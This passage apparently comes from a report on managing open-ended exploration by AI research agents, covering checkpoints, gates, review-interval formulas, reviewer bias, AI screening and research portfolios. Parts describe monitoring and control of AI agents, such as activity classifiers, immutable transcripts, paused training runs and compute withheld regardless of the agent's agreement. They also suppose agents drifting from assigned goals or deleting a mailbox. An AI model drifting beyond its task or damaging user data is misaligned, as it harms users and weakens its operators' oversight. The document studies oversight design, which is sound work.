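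Even a complete count of successes would overstate the reserve's effect, because some of the same scientists would have pursued the same ideas with other money. Estimating which results would not otherwise have happened requires a comparison with similar laboratories that had a smaller share or none. The 2015 change is a poor natural experiment because it altered the permitted range for all the national security laboratories at once.

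### The 15% and 20% rules at 3M and Google

The best-known fixed shares come from companies, and the evidence for them is weaker still. The manufacturer 3M has long let its technical staff spend up to 15% of their working time on projects they choose themselves. In a letter to investors before Google's 2004 share offering, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote that they encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time, in addition to their regular projects, on whatever they thought would most benefit the company. Page and Brin credited this custom with the prototypes of Google News and of an advertising product, AdSense for content, but conceded that most risky projects come to nothing.

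We can't tell from either example how much a 15% or 20% rule achieves. That would require knowing how many hours employees actually spent under it, how many projects they started, and what comparable employees produced without it. Companies have good reason to tell investors and recruits about the products that worked, and we rarely hear about the many companies that tried something similar and got nothing from it. A list of celebrated rules at successful firms would look much the same whether the rules caused the success or the firms could afford them because they were already successful.

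The terms are also looser than a fixed share of working time. 3M's 15% is optional, so an employee with a deadline may use none of it. Google's 20% comes on top of regular projects, so in practice it could mean longer hours with no reduction in assigned work. The working week also limits how much one employee can explore, but a research system that can start copies of itself has no such limit unless its operators impose one.

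In the usual account of 3M's Post-it Note, a 3M chemist named Spencer Silver was trying to make a strong adhesive in 1968 and produced a weak one that peeled off cleanly. It was a by-product of assigned work and had no evident use. About six years later a colleague, Art Fry, wanted bookmarks that would stay put in his hymnal, and he used his 15% time to develop the idea. 3M launched the notes across the United States in 1980. An annual tally of results would have counted the adhesive as a failure for years, and Fry could turn it into a product in his free time only because somebody had kept it and gone on talking about it.

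## Human review at set intervals

A checkpoint requires someone to review the results at a time set in advance. Reserving a fixed share of compute for exploration doesn't require anyone to read the results, or to keep a failed experiment as someone at 3M kept the weak adhesive. Without a checkpoint, an unproductive line of research can continue until its compute runs out.

### What happens at a checkpoint

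The agent in the earlier example was assigned to speed up a training algorithm but has started to study why two unrelated networks make the same mistakes. A checkpoint on that study could work as follows.

1. Once the line has used a set amount of compute, the program that runs the agent saves a copy of its files. The agent submits a report with its question, every experiment it ran (failures included), its reading of the results, and the experiments it wants to run next, with their cost.
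2. A reviewer reads the report alongside the logs of what the agent actually ran.
3. The reviewer continues, redirects or stops the line. Continuing it means releasing enough compute to reach the next checkpoint. Redirecting it means changing the question, perhaps to the mistakes of networks trained with the algorithm the agent is supposed to improve. If the reviewer stops the line, its files can go into an archive where other lines can find them.
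4. The program carries out the decision by granting or withholding compute, so the agent doesn't have to agree.

The reviewer needs the logs because the report is only the agent's own account of its work. OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can alter them before an investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Open-ended work should also be recorded as it happens because, as Sheth and colleagues point out, small early differences can take a run in a completely different direction, which makes it hard to find out how a result arose by running the system again.

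### Gates and inspections

At a gate, work stops until a reviewer approves it. During an inspection, work continues, and the reviewer can stop it afterwards. The two differ most when the reviewer is slow or never answers, because only inspected work continues in the meantime.

Suppose the system in the model uses 10 units of compute a day, so that each stage of a line takes one day, and the reviewer needs two days to answer. With gates after stages one and two, a line takes seven days instead of three. If the machines sit idle during the four days of waiting, 40 units of compute go unused, which is more than the 30 the line uses. If the system returns to its assigned goal while it waits, it wastes almost no compute and the line just finishes later.

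With an inspection after stage one, the reviewer answers at the end of day three, just as stage three finishes and no work is left to stop. An inspection limits spending on a line of research only if the reviewer works faster than the system, so a gate is safer where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo.

AI developers have begun to use gates on their own training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given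 context. OpenAI's proposal moves the argument earlier, to training. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes a model harder to analyse with the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power.

According to the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. They also call for written dissents as pre-mortems, in which people assume the run has gone wrong and explain why. The blogger would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers, so the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

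OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to its next stage, such as from research to employee use. The company acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. A checkpoint can also require that a condition be met instead of a reviewer's approval. In August 2026, OpenAI kept many workloads for its Astra models paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments.

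OpenAI also monitored its models alongside these gates. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Work continued by default until an alert pointed to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI then expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company estimated that this monitoring added 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

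All of these controls concern safety. At a checkpoint in open-ended research, reviewers may also have to decide whether a line of research is worth continuing, and that decision needs a different standard of proof. An operator can reasonably demand evidence that the next experiments are safe, but demanding evidence that they will be useful would effectively ban goal-unrelated exploration, because no such evidence exists at that stage.

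### How often to review

Frequent reviews use up reviewers' time, and infrequent ones let drift continue longer before anyone notices. A short calculation balances these two effects. Let $T$ be the compute a system uses between reviews and $c$ the reviewer time one review takes, converted to the same units. Drift begins at a rate $r$ per unit of compute and then wastes $w$ per unit until the next review catches it.

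One review per interval costs $c/T$ for each unit of compute. The chance that drift begins during an interval is about $rT$. If it does, it begins halfway through on average, so it lasts for $T/2$ units and wastes $wT/2$. Multiplying the two gives an expected waste of $rwT^2/2$ per interval, or $rwT/2$ per unit. The total cost per unit is therefore about

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{rwT}{2},$$

which is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

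$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rw}}.$$

Suppose a review uses the equivalent of 4 units of compute and drifting work is a complete loss, so $c = 4$ and $w = 1$. If drift begins on average once every 200 units ($r = 0.005$), the best interval is 40 units, and the combined loss from reviews and drift is 0.2 units per unit of compute. If drift begins four times as often ($r = 0.02$), the best interval halves to 20 units and the combined loss doubles to 0.4.

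The formula is an approximation that holds when $rT$ is small. It assumes that drift begins at a constant rate and that every review catches it. If drift begins at random, the exact share of compute spent drifting is

$$1 - \frac{1-e^{-rT}}{rT},$$

which is slightly less than $rT/2$. Using this expression moves the best intervals to about 43 and 23 units, a small correction compared with the uncertainty about $r$, which nobody has measured for a system of this kind. Fortunately the interval doesn't have to be precise. By the approximate formula, an interval twice as long as the best one, or half as long, raises the total cost by only 25%.

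Harm is harder to model. An operator could represent it with a larger $w$, so that each unit of drifting work destroys more than its own value. At $w = 25$ and the lower rate of drift, the best interval shrinks to 8 units, and reviews and drift together lose 1 unit per unit of compute, as much as the same compute would produce on the assigned goal. If drift can do more damage than that, no review interval is short enough to make the work worthwhile. An agent that might delete somebody's mailbox needs continuous monitoring or, more simply, no access to the mailbox.

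The shorter interval also conflicts with the payoff lag. A line needs 30 units to pay off, so with reviews every 40 units it can finish before anyone reviews it. With reviews every 20 units, it is reviewed after two of its three stages, before it has any results. Actual lags may be far longer. Sheth and colleagues cite FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to search for useful programs, which ran for about a million iterations before it found a useful rule for packing items into bins.

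An operator can avoid part of this conflict by separating the two jobs of a review. At 20 units, the reviewer can check that the agent is still studying the question it stated and that somebody understands its experiments. The reviewer can wait until 30 units to judge whether the line of research was worth running.

### What reviewers' mistakes cost

Because most lines are worthless, stopping them before the verdict would free compute for others. Suppose the system has 300 units of compute for exploration, which without review is enough for 10 lines and an average of 0.50 stepping stones. If reviews after stages one and two each stop 60% of the worthless lines that reach them, a worthless line uses 15.6 units on average instead of 30, and the system can start almost twice as many lines.

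The reviewers will also stop some stepping stones. If each review wrongly stops a share $e$ of them, only $(1-e)^2$ survive both, and the average number found is

$$\frac{300 \times 0.05\,(1-e)^2}{0.95 \times 15.6 + 0.05 \times 10\,[1+(1-e)+(1-e)^2]}.$$

The table gives the results, along with those for a single review after stage one and for two reviews that each use 4 units of the same budget. The bottom row shows the average compute per line.

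| Stepping stones wrongly stopped at each review | One free review | Two free reviews | Two reviews at 4 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

With an error rate of 10%, two free reviews raise the number of discoveries by half, from 0.50 to 0.75. At 30%, they lower it slightly, to 0.46. At 60%, reviewers stop stepping stones as often as worthless lines, so their choices are no better than chance. The system then loses about 70% of its discoveries because so few lines reach stage three. Two free reviews help only if each wrongly stops fewer than about 27% of stepping stones. If each review uses 4 units, that limit falls to about 15%.

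A second review is often a bad idea in this model. It adds almost nothing when the reviewers are good (0.75 with two reviews, 0.73 with one) and turns a gain into a loss when they are mediocre (0.46 with two, 0.57 with one), because reviewers get two chances to reject each stepping stone. This assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent between the two reviews. If the same person reads both reports with the same prejudices, the second review helps less and harms less.

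Lenient reviews can also help. For example, a reviewer might stop 60% of worthless lines and 30% of stepping stones when strict, but only 30% and 5% when lenient. If reviews used no resources, two lenient ones would find 0.61 stepping stones on average, compared with 0.46 for two strict ones. In this example, letting more worthless work through does less harm than stopping more stepping stones.

### How people judge unfamiliar research

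Real reviewers' place in that table depends on whether they can recognise a stepping stone before it leads to a result. Some evidence comes from human research funding. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 pairings. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, so an operator can't assume that a specialist will score a line of research higher than an outsider would.

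Random assignment makes it unlikely that the novel proposals happened to get harsher evaluators. But some of the low scores may have been justified, since highly novel projects may fail more often. The experiment therefore doesn't give a value for $e$. It does suggest that reviewers would reject unfamiliar lines of research more often, and if stepping stones tend to look unfamiliar, $e$ will be higher than one would expect from the reviewers' general competence.

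In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied citations to research articles published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more credit for more distant combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the 1% most cited in the long run, but less likely to be among the most cited over short periods. Their citation counts also varied more, and they tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors.

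Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to worth, and every paper in the sample had already passed peer review. Still, the reversal over time is a problem for anyone who plans to review research at short intervals, because a reviewer who relied on early reception would have undervalued the group of papers with the best chance of great influence. Some research funders respond by giving longer grants and tolerating more early failure. The reviewer of an AI system may have even less to go on, since an unpublished line of research that is three days old has had no reception.

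In the model, all stepping stones are equally valuable and equally likely to get past a reviewer. If the most valuable ones are also the strangest, counting stepping stones understates the damage a cautious reviewer does.

### People choosing stepping stones

People have done much better in a simpler setting. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, returned to the deceptive mazes and put a person in charge of the search. The screen showed 12 robots at a time, each as a trail through the maze. The user picked the promising ones and pressed one of three buttons. The first bred a single new generation, the second ran novelty search from the chosen robots until it had found enough new behaviours to fill the screen, and the third ran an ordinary search for the goal.

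Six people who knew about evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times. They could start again if they got stuck, but Woolley and Stanley still counted the abandoned trials. The table gives the number of simulated trials needed to find a robot that reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs of each method per maze.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Human selection with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
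| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Objective search with rewards along the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Objective search by distance to the goal | 55,066 | only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

The users made about 30 choices per run, roughly one for every 230 trials. They asked for novelty search 48% of the time in the medium maze and 59% in the hard one. Including the time users took to decide, a run lasted about five minutes in the medium maze and under seven in the hard one. Novelty search alone took about three times as long, so occasional human review saved both time and computation.

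The users could see the maze, which may explain their advantage. To address this, Woolley and Stanley added the third method in the table, which rewarded robots for passing points along the correct route. It did about as well as novelty search and much worse than the people did, so knowing the route can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that people also noticed signs that are hard to score, such as a robot looping back on itself for no reason. However, people can use a map more flexibly than a fixed reward for following the route allows. Woolley and Stanley concede that only further experiments can settle whether people have equally useful hunches in other domains.

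The users also knew what they were looking for, so this was within-goal exploration, and they could judge each candidate at a glance. The website Picbreeder came closer to goal-unrelated exploration. Its visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked from sets of 15, and could continue from pictures that other visitors had published. Nobody set a target, and visitors produced a recognisable skull in 74 generations. In earlier work, Woolley and Stanley gave an automated search the finished skull as its objective, and it failed to reproduce the skull in 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each.

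That comparison somewhat favors the visitors, who only had to find something interesting, while the automated search had to find one particular picture. It is still good evidence that people can follow a series of stepping stones without knowing where it leads, at least when looking takes a second and a bad choice does no harm.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Judging a report on a novel experiment takes much longer than judging a picture. Suppose each report takes two hours to review, so one full-time reviewer can handle 20 a week. If the system spends 1,000 units a week on exploration and is reviewed every 20 units, it submits 50 reports a week.

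With gates, a shortage of reviewers limits the system to 400 exploratory units a week, because the remaining lines are waiting for review. With inspections, the system continues at full speed, but control weakens as the interval between reviews stretches to 50 units. By the exact expression above, at the higher rate of drift ($r = 0.02$), the share of compute spent drifting rises to 37%, from 18% with reviews every 20 units. If the operator then gives the system ten times the compute without hiring more reviewers, the interval grows to 500 units and the share to 90%.

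Delays become a problem well before reviewers are fully occupied. If reports from many systems arrive at random and review times are exponentially distributed, queueing theory gives an average wait of $u/(1-u)$ times the average review time, where $u$ is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. If a review takes two hours on average, a report waits an average of two hours when the reviewer is busy half the time and 18 working hours when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. An operator who wants prompt answers therefore has to pay for reviewers who are often idle.

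Tired reviewers may also judge badly. Woolley and Stanley cite an earlier finding that people who evolve designs by hand typically give up after 10 to 20 generations. To deal with fatigue, they left most of the exploration to novelty search and had the user make only a few choices.

Giving the human more control at each step doesn't necessarily help. In *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 54 researchers developed research proposals with AI agents at one of three levels of control. At the lowest level, the researcher supplied keywords and adjusted the initial ideas, and the agents did the rest. At the middle level, the researcher could also choose which literature to use and adjust sections of the proposal through prompts. At the highest level, the researcher could edit directly and give detailed feedback throughout.

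The researchers didn't feel steadily more creatively supported as their control increased. The lowest and highest levels of control had different benefits and made different demands on their effort. Participants reported spending less effort coming up with ideas but more checking them and making sense of the system. These are mostly reports of how the work felt, so an operator can't use them to determine which level produces better research. They do suggest that reviewers will spend most of their time on verification, and that a checkpoint with many options for detailed steering could take longer without feeling much more productive.

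The complexity budgets that Sheth and colleagues suggest could help ration reviewers' time by limiting how far each new result may differ from the one before. Each step would be easier to follow and quicker to review, but the limit might also rule out some of the best moves. In one Picbreeder family tree, people got from a face to an eye, then to a frog and finally to a car. A tight limit on change would have made the step from the eye to the frog hard to approve.

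### Whether AI should screen the reports

The other way is to let AI read the reports first. Sheth and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which monitors that need little compute check everything and pass worrying cases to more capable supervisors that need more. OpenAI's classifiers and automated investigators follow this pattern. At OpenAI's estimate of 20%, monitoring 300 exploratory units would use up to 60 more, enough for two complete lines. That could be worthwhile for catching security breaches. Judging which lines are promising is much harder, and a screen that repeats the human bias against novelty would remove lines before any person saw them.

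A recreation of Picbreeder gives some idea of how AI selectors behave without a goal. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the site's visitors with AI models that can interpret images, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, an agent started from a published picture or from scratch, chose parents from 15 pictures per generation for 20 generations, and published one result. Each run collected 2,000 pictures, and each setting had six runs. The researchers required 20 generations because agents that could decide when to publish had done so quickly, ending their sessions.

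The table compares the resulting collections. The first two measures are higher when the pictures vary more in what they depict and how they look. The last is higher when the pictures descend evenly from many ancestors rather than mostly from a few.

| Who made the choices | Variety of subjects | Variety of appearance | Evenness of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.692 | 0.612 | 0.540 |
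| AI agents, standard setting | 0.696 | 0.614 | 0.235 |
| AI agents, 25% random actions | 0.717 | 0.638 | 0.249 |
| AI agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.734 | 0.665 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.730 | 0.681 | 0.363 |

In the standard setting, the agents' collections were barely more varied than those produced by random selection, although their pictures resembled recognisable objects more often. The agents kept returning to the same parents. Replacing a quarter of their actions during evolution with random ones made the pictures more varied, but the agents still branched from a few favourites. Earle and colleagues warn that this "stubborn favoritism" could be a barrier to open-ended search.

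Agents that could see one previous step of the session did a little better than agents that saw none, producing fewer duplicates. When agents could see ten steps, the collections became less varied again, and several runs filled up with near-identical soda cans seen from above.

Personalities helped most with variety. Another language model wrote these short descriptions of temperament and tastes, and each agent received one at random at the start of a session. With 1,000 personalities, the agents' pictures were as varied in subject as people's, but 10–20% of those pictures were dense, uninterpretable patterns that the measure counted as highly varied. With only ten personalities, an agent told to seek the red of terracotta clay produced many nearly identical red swatches.

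Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the company's summary of a study it ran with academic partners, concludes that people seem better than AI agents at recognising a fortunate accident and pursuing it. The results fit that conclusion, but the experiment measured whole collections of pictures, not individual moments of recognition, so other explanations are possible. The difference may also arise because the human visitors were many different people, while the agents in any one run were copies of a single model. Newer models may do better, although Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro in this test.

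This pattern is worrying, although choosing pictures is very different from reviewing research and none of this evidence measures how often an AI screen would reject a stepping stone. A screener that consistently favours one kind of line would send human reviewers similar lines, and they couldn't tell what was missing from the ones they received. It seems safer to let AI remove exact duplicates and flag possible dangers, but not reject a line because it looks uninteresting. Several screeners with different instructions could each nominate lines for human review, as long as somebody checks that they aren't nominating the research equivalent of those uninterpretable patterns.

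Operators could test any reviewer, human or AI, by letting some rejected lines run to completion. In the model, if a first review stops 60% of worthless lines and 30% of stepping stones, only about one stopped line in 39 is a stepping stone. Finishing each stopped line takes another 20 units, so the operator would use about 780 units, on average, to find one stepping stone that was wrongly stopped. An organisation with thousands of lines in progress could spare that many units, but a single system with 1,000 units in total could not, so its operator would have to choose a review policy without knowing how good the reviewer is.

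## Spreading exploration across a portfolio, as research funders do

An operator who doesn't know how good a reviewer is can at least avoid relying on any single verdict. Research funders do this by backing many projects at once, expecting most to fail and a few to make up for the rest. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to an organisation that allocates research funds, and suggest that successful funding systems could offer lessons for making such a search safe. They caution that it is unclear how well those lessons would carry over to computational search. Nearly all the evidence below comes from people, including biologists, weapons engineers and volunteers running an imaginary lemonade stand.

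### How a portfolio works

A portfolio divides the exploration budget into tiers, each with its own rules. Here is how the tiers could work for the agent assigned to speed up a training algorithm.

1. The operator sorts proposed lines by their distance from the goal. A near line might ask why the algorithm slows down on small networks. The study of why two unrelated networks make the same mistakes would go in a middle tier, and a puzzle in number theory that the agent met while checking a proof would go in the far tier.
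2. Each tier has its own budget, so lines compete only with others in the same tier. A near proposal needs an argument that it will help the goal. A far proposal needs only a clear question and experiments that are safe to run.
3. Each line receives its compute in stages of 10 units. To get the next stage, it must have run the experiments it promised, whether or not they worked.
4. The operator limits how many lines in a tier may pursue the same idea.
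5. After many lines have finished, the operator judges the tier by its best results and sets its next budget. A single failed line doesn't count against it.

The operator can also close some areas altogether. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for this, in which a search receives a list of desirable niches and a list of undesirable ones. It must find good solutions for the first list without ever discovering any for the second. Nobody knows how reliably a search could do this, since it may have to pass close to forbidden results to reach permitted ones.

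To see why the tiers need separate budgets, suppose one in five near lines gives a result worth 200 units, and one in 20 far lines gives a stepping stone worth 1,000. Each line takes 30 units, and the operator has a budget of 300.

| Lines | Average value | Chance of any success | Chance of a stepping stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 near | 400 | 89.3% | 0% |
| 5 near, 5 far | 450 | 74.6% | 22.6% |
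| 10 far | 500 | 40.1% | 40.1% |

A reviewer who ranked proposals by chance of success would pick only near lines, and one who ranked them by average value would pick only far lines. With only far lines, the operator would spend 300 units and get nothing about six times in ten. The mixture is not the best choice on average, but it is less sensitive to a bad guess. If stepping stones are five times rarer than assumed, the ten far lines return 100 units on average and the mixture returns 250.

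The tiers also need different timetables for step 5. If near lines succeed one time in five, 14 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so after that many the operator can reasonably doubt the tier. The same doubt about the far tier would require 59 failures in a row, which would take 1,770 units, more than the model system has in total. The operator of one modest system therefore has to take the far tier largely on trust, although a national funder can learn whether its own far tier works.

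### When ten lines are really two

All of these figures assume that the lines succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that the ten far lines form two groups of five, and the lines in each group succeed or fail together because they rest on the same idea. Each line still has a one-in-20 chance, so the average number of stepping stones is still 0.5. But the chance of finding at least one is now $1-0.95^2$.

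| Grouping of ten far lines | Average number of stepping stones | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent lines | 0.5 | 40.1% |
| Five pairs | 0.5 | 22.6% |
| Two groups of five | 0.5 | 9.75% |
| One group of ten | 0.5 | 5% |

With two groups, the system finds nothing 90.25% of the time, five stepping stones 9.5% of the time, and ten 0.25% of the time. Five versions of one discovery are rarely worth five times as much as one. If only the first stepping stone counts and it is worth 1,000 units, ten independent lines gain an average of 101 units after costs, while the two groups lose an average of about 202.

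This is a particular danger for a research system made of many copies of one model. The copies share all their training, whereas scientists who apply to a funder have had different teachers and read different books, so their mistakes are partly independent. Separate runs of the same agent can still settle in different idea basins, but the AI agents that bred pictures kept going back to the same few parents. Neither result shows how often two copies would propose research that succeeds or fails together. Using models from several developers may help less than it appears to if the developers trained them on similar material.

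Ecoffet and colleagues suggest an experiment that could measure how independent the lines in a portfolio are. They would run an open-ended search for a fixed time, split it into several runs with different random seeds, and see how far the runs diverge. They want to know whether anyone can predict what such a search will produce, but the result would also matter to an operator with a portfolio. If the runs stay close together, the system is more predictable, but the operator's ten lines may provide only as much variety as two. If the runs diverge widely, the lines are more independent, but the operator learns less about the others from testing one run.

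An operator who can recognise duplicates can save a lot of compute by dropping them. Running one line from each of the two groups takes 60 units instead of 300 and has the same 9.75% chance of success. The remaining 240 units are enough to explore eight new ideas, if the system has any.

A good idea can fail through bad execution, but trying a new idea is a better use of compute than repeating an old one, as long as the new idea is equally promising. Suppose one idea in ten is sound and each attempt at a sound idea succeeds half the time, so that one attempt in 20 succeeds on average. Ten ideas tried once each have a 40.1% chance of at least one success, compared with 32.3% for five ideas tried twice and 18.4% for two ideas tried five times. Repeats make more sense when new ideas run short, or when a first attempt fails for a reason that somebody can fix.

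### Tolerating early failure

A portfolio also has to give researchers a reason to propose risky lines. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, works out what that takes in a model with two periods. In each period, a worker can use a familiar method that succeeds with probability $p$, or try a new one whose chance of success nobody knows. At first the new method looks worse, with an estimated chance $q < p$. If it succeeds once, the estimate rises to $s > p$ and the worker keeps using it. If it fails, the worker goes back to the familiar method. Trying the new method gives the higher total when

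$$q > p - \frac{p(s-p)}{1+(s-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $s = 0.8$, the threshold is about 0.385. A method can therefore look clearly worse than the familiar one and still be worth trying, because the worker can reuse it if it succeeds and drop it if it fails.

Manso then adds an employer and the possibility that the worker shirks. If the employer pays for each success, the worker has a reason to stick to the familiar method. Under the best contract for exploration, the employer tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success. The order of results therefore affects pay, so someone who starts well and then fails earns less than someone who starts badly and then succeeds, and may earn less than someone who fails twice. The employer also has to commit to this contract in advance and give prompt feedback on results.

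US biomedical funding offers a comparison outside the model. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints scientists for several years, tolerates early failure and leaves them free to change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually support a defined project, and a failed project makes the next grant harder to get. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of scientists funded in these two ways.

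HHMI picks scientists who are already outstanding, so a simple comparison with other scientists would mostly reflect that selection. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, giving more weight to those whose records resembled those of HHMI appointees, and looked at how each group's output changed over time. The HHMI investigators went on to produce highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also produced more papers that did badly by their own earlier standards, as one would expect if they were taking more risks and not merely getting better.

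The weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records, and HHMI's selectors may have spotted promise that publications and prizes didn't show. An appointment also brings money and prestige, so the comparison can't show how much HHMI's patience contributed. It also provides little evidence of how patience affects average scientists, since everyone in the comparison was distinguished.

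A laboratory experiment can avoid these problems by assigning the contracts at random. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, had 379 people run a computerised lemonade stand. Over 20 periods, most of the subjects chose a location, a price, a colour, and the amounts of sugar and lemon, with more than six million possible combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district and said he had never tried the other locations. The best location was the school, but it was profitable only if the subject also changed the recipe and price, so moving there without those changes looked like a mistake.

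The table shows how five contracts affected the share of subjects who found the school. Under the last two, the game ended after ten periods if profits so far were below 800 francs, the experiment's currency.

| Contract | Subjects | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 47 | 80% |
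| Last 10 periods, with the threat of an early end | 71 | 45% |
| The same threat, with 250 francs if the game ended early | 78 | 65% |

Tolerating early failure helped most when subjects were still rewarded for later success. Subjects paid only for their later profits tried other locations in 82% of the first ten periods, compared with 51% for those paid on all 20 periods. Subjects on a fixed wage also explored, but less carefully, and only 55% of them kept proper notes of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those paid for later profits.

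Ederer and Manso designed the game so that exploration would be profitable, and subjects could see their profits after every period. The game also tested only within-goal exploration, because profit was the only score. The experiment is good evidence that early rewards can keep people from exploring, but it doesn't show how much exploration is worthwhile when most alternatives are useless.

### Stopping lines early

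The threat of an early end cut the success rate from 80% to 45%, which seems to be evidence against stopping weak projects quickly. Programmes modelled on the US defence research agency ARPA, now called DARPA, partly rely on this practice. A programme manager with a limited term sets milestones, and can end a project that misses them and move the money elsewhere.

But the damage in the lemonade experiment depended on the threshold Ederer and Manso chose. Subjects could reach 800 francs by following the old manager's advice, so the threat of termination punished exploration in particular. If a far line's milestone is only to finish its planned experiments and report them honestly, a researcher can't meet it by retreating to safe work. In Manso's theory, the threat of termination can either help or hurt exploration overall, because it discourages shirking but also makes conventional work more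 attractive.

Early stopping also lets an operator start more lines. With the 300 units that ten complete lines would use, the operator could start 16 lines, keep the best eight after stage one and the best six after stage two. The three stages would use 160, 80 and 60 units. Sixteen lines contain 0.8 stepping stones on average, compared with 0.5 for ten, so early stopping could raise discoveries by as much as 60%. If the operator picked the survivors at random, however, only 37.5% of the stepping stones would reach the end, for an average of 0.3. To match the ten complete lines, 62.5% have to survive. The operator must therefore judge lines that have produced no results much better than chance, which is hard for far lines. It is more realistic in the near tier, where an early result may help predict the final one.

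ARPA's famous successes, such as the ARPANET, a precursor of the internet, can't show whether its managers have this skill, because they are all projects that somebody allowed to continue. When a manager stops a project in its first year, we seldom learn whether stopping it was a mistake.

The payment of 250 francs brought the success rate back up to 65%, which suggests that early stopping does less harm when the people affected lose less from it. A portfolio could do something roughly similar by returning a stopped line's unspent compute to the same tier. The far tier then wouldn't shrink each time one of its lines ended, and whoever proposed lines for it would have less reason to choose safe ones.

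### How far back to look

In step 5, the operator judges a tier by its best results, but that judgment can depend on how much time the research has had to produce them. Two American studies in the 1960s traced successful technologies back to the research behind them and reached opposite conclusions about research without a practical aim.

The first study was *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Teams of specialists searched 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a radar and a cargo aircraft, for ideas that earlier equipment had not used. They described 710 events, each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. In 61% of them, the researchers were trying to meet a specific system requirement. More than 85% of the technological events occurred after a group working on applications had defined the problem. The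 most benefit came from technology research by people who knew what problems the engineers faced. A funder guided by these findings would put nearly all of its budget into the near tier.

The second study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), was the National Science Foundation's response to Hindsight's findings. It covered magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. About 70% of the events it traced were research with no mission behind it, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The history of ferrites, for instance, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with computers in the early 1950s.

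Project Hindsight counted only contributions made after the Second World War and spent about three months on each system. It found that basic research directed at an assigned problem took about nine years to reach use, while some undirected research took 20 or more. A window of about 20 years would therefore catch most of the directed research but miss much of the undirected. Suppose that directed research takes 4 to 14 years to reach use and undirected research takes 10 to 40, with every delay in each range equally likely, and that the two kinds supply equal numbers of ideas. A 20-year window would catch all of the directed work and a third of the undirected, so directed research would appear to supply 75% of the ideas. A 50-year window would catch all of both and show the even split.

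The window probably isn't the whole explanation. If a large body of older undirected work lay just beyond it, the number of events should have risen towards the early end of the period. Instead it fell sharply, though some of the fall could be because old work is harder to trace. The two studies also sorted research differently. Hindsight's definition of an event could leave out science that nobody had yet turned into engineering, while under the categories in TRACES, some work with a general purpose but no specific application could count as undirected. Each study's conclusion also suited its sponsor.

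The Hindsight report itself warned against using its findings to judge the value of basic science. It noted that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics or the behaviour of electrons in solids would hardly have invented the transistor. Both studies also started from successes and worked backwards, so neither shows how many undirected projects led nowhere. An operator would need to know that to set a far tier's budget.

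They do suggest that an operator who reviews every tier after the same short interval will tend to cut the far tier first, even if it is the more valuable one. Reviews have to look back further than the time a tier takes to produce useful results, and they have to credit lines that ended long ago for the later work they contributed to. Tracing those contributions is easier in AI systems. Hindsight took about 40 years of staff time to reconstruct who had used what, whereas a research system can record each file that a line opens. Those records would still overstate how much some lines relied on earlier work, since an agent may open a file and learn nothing from it.

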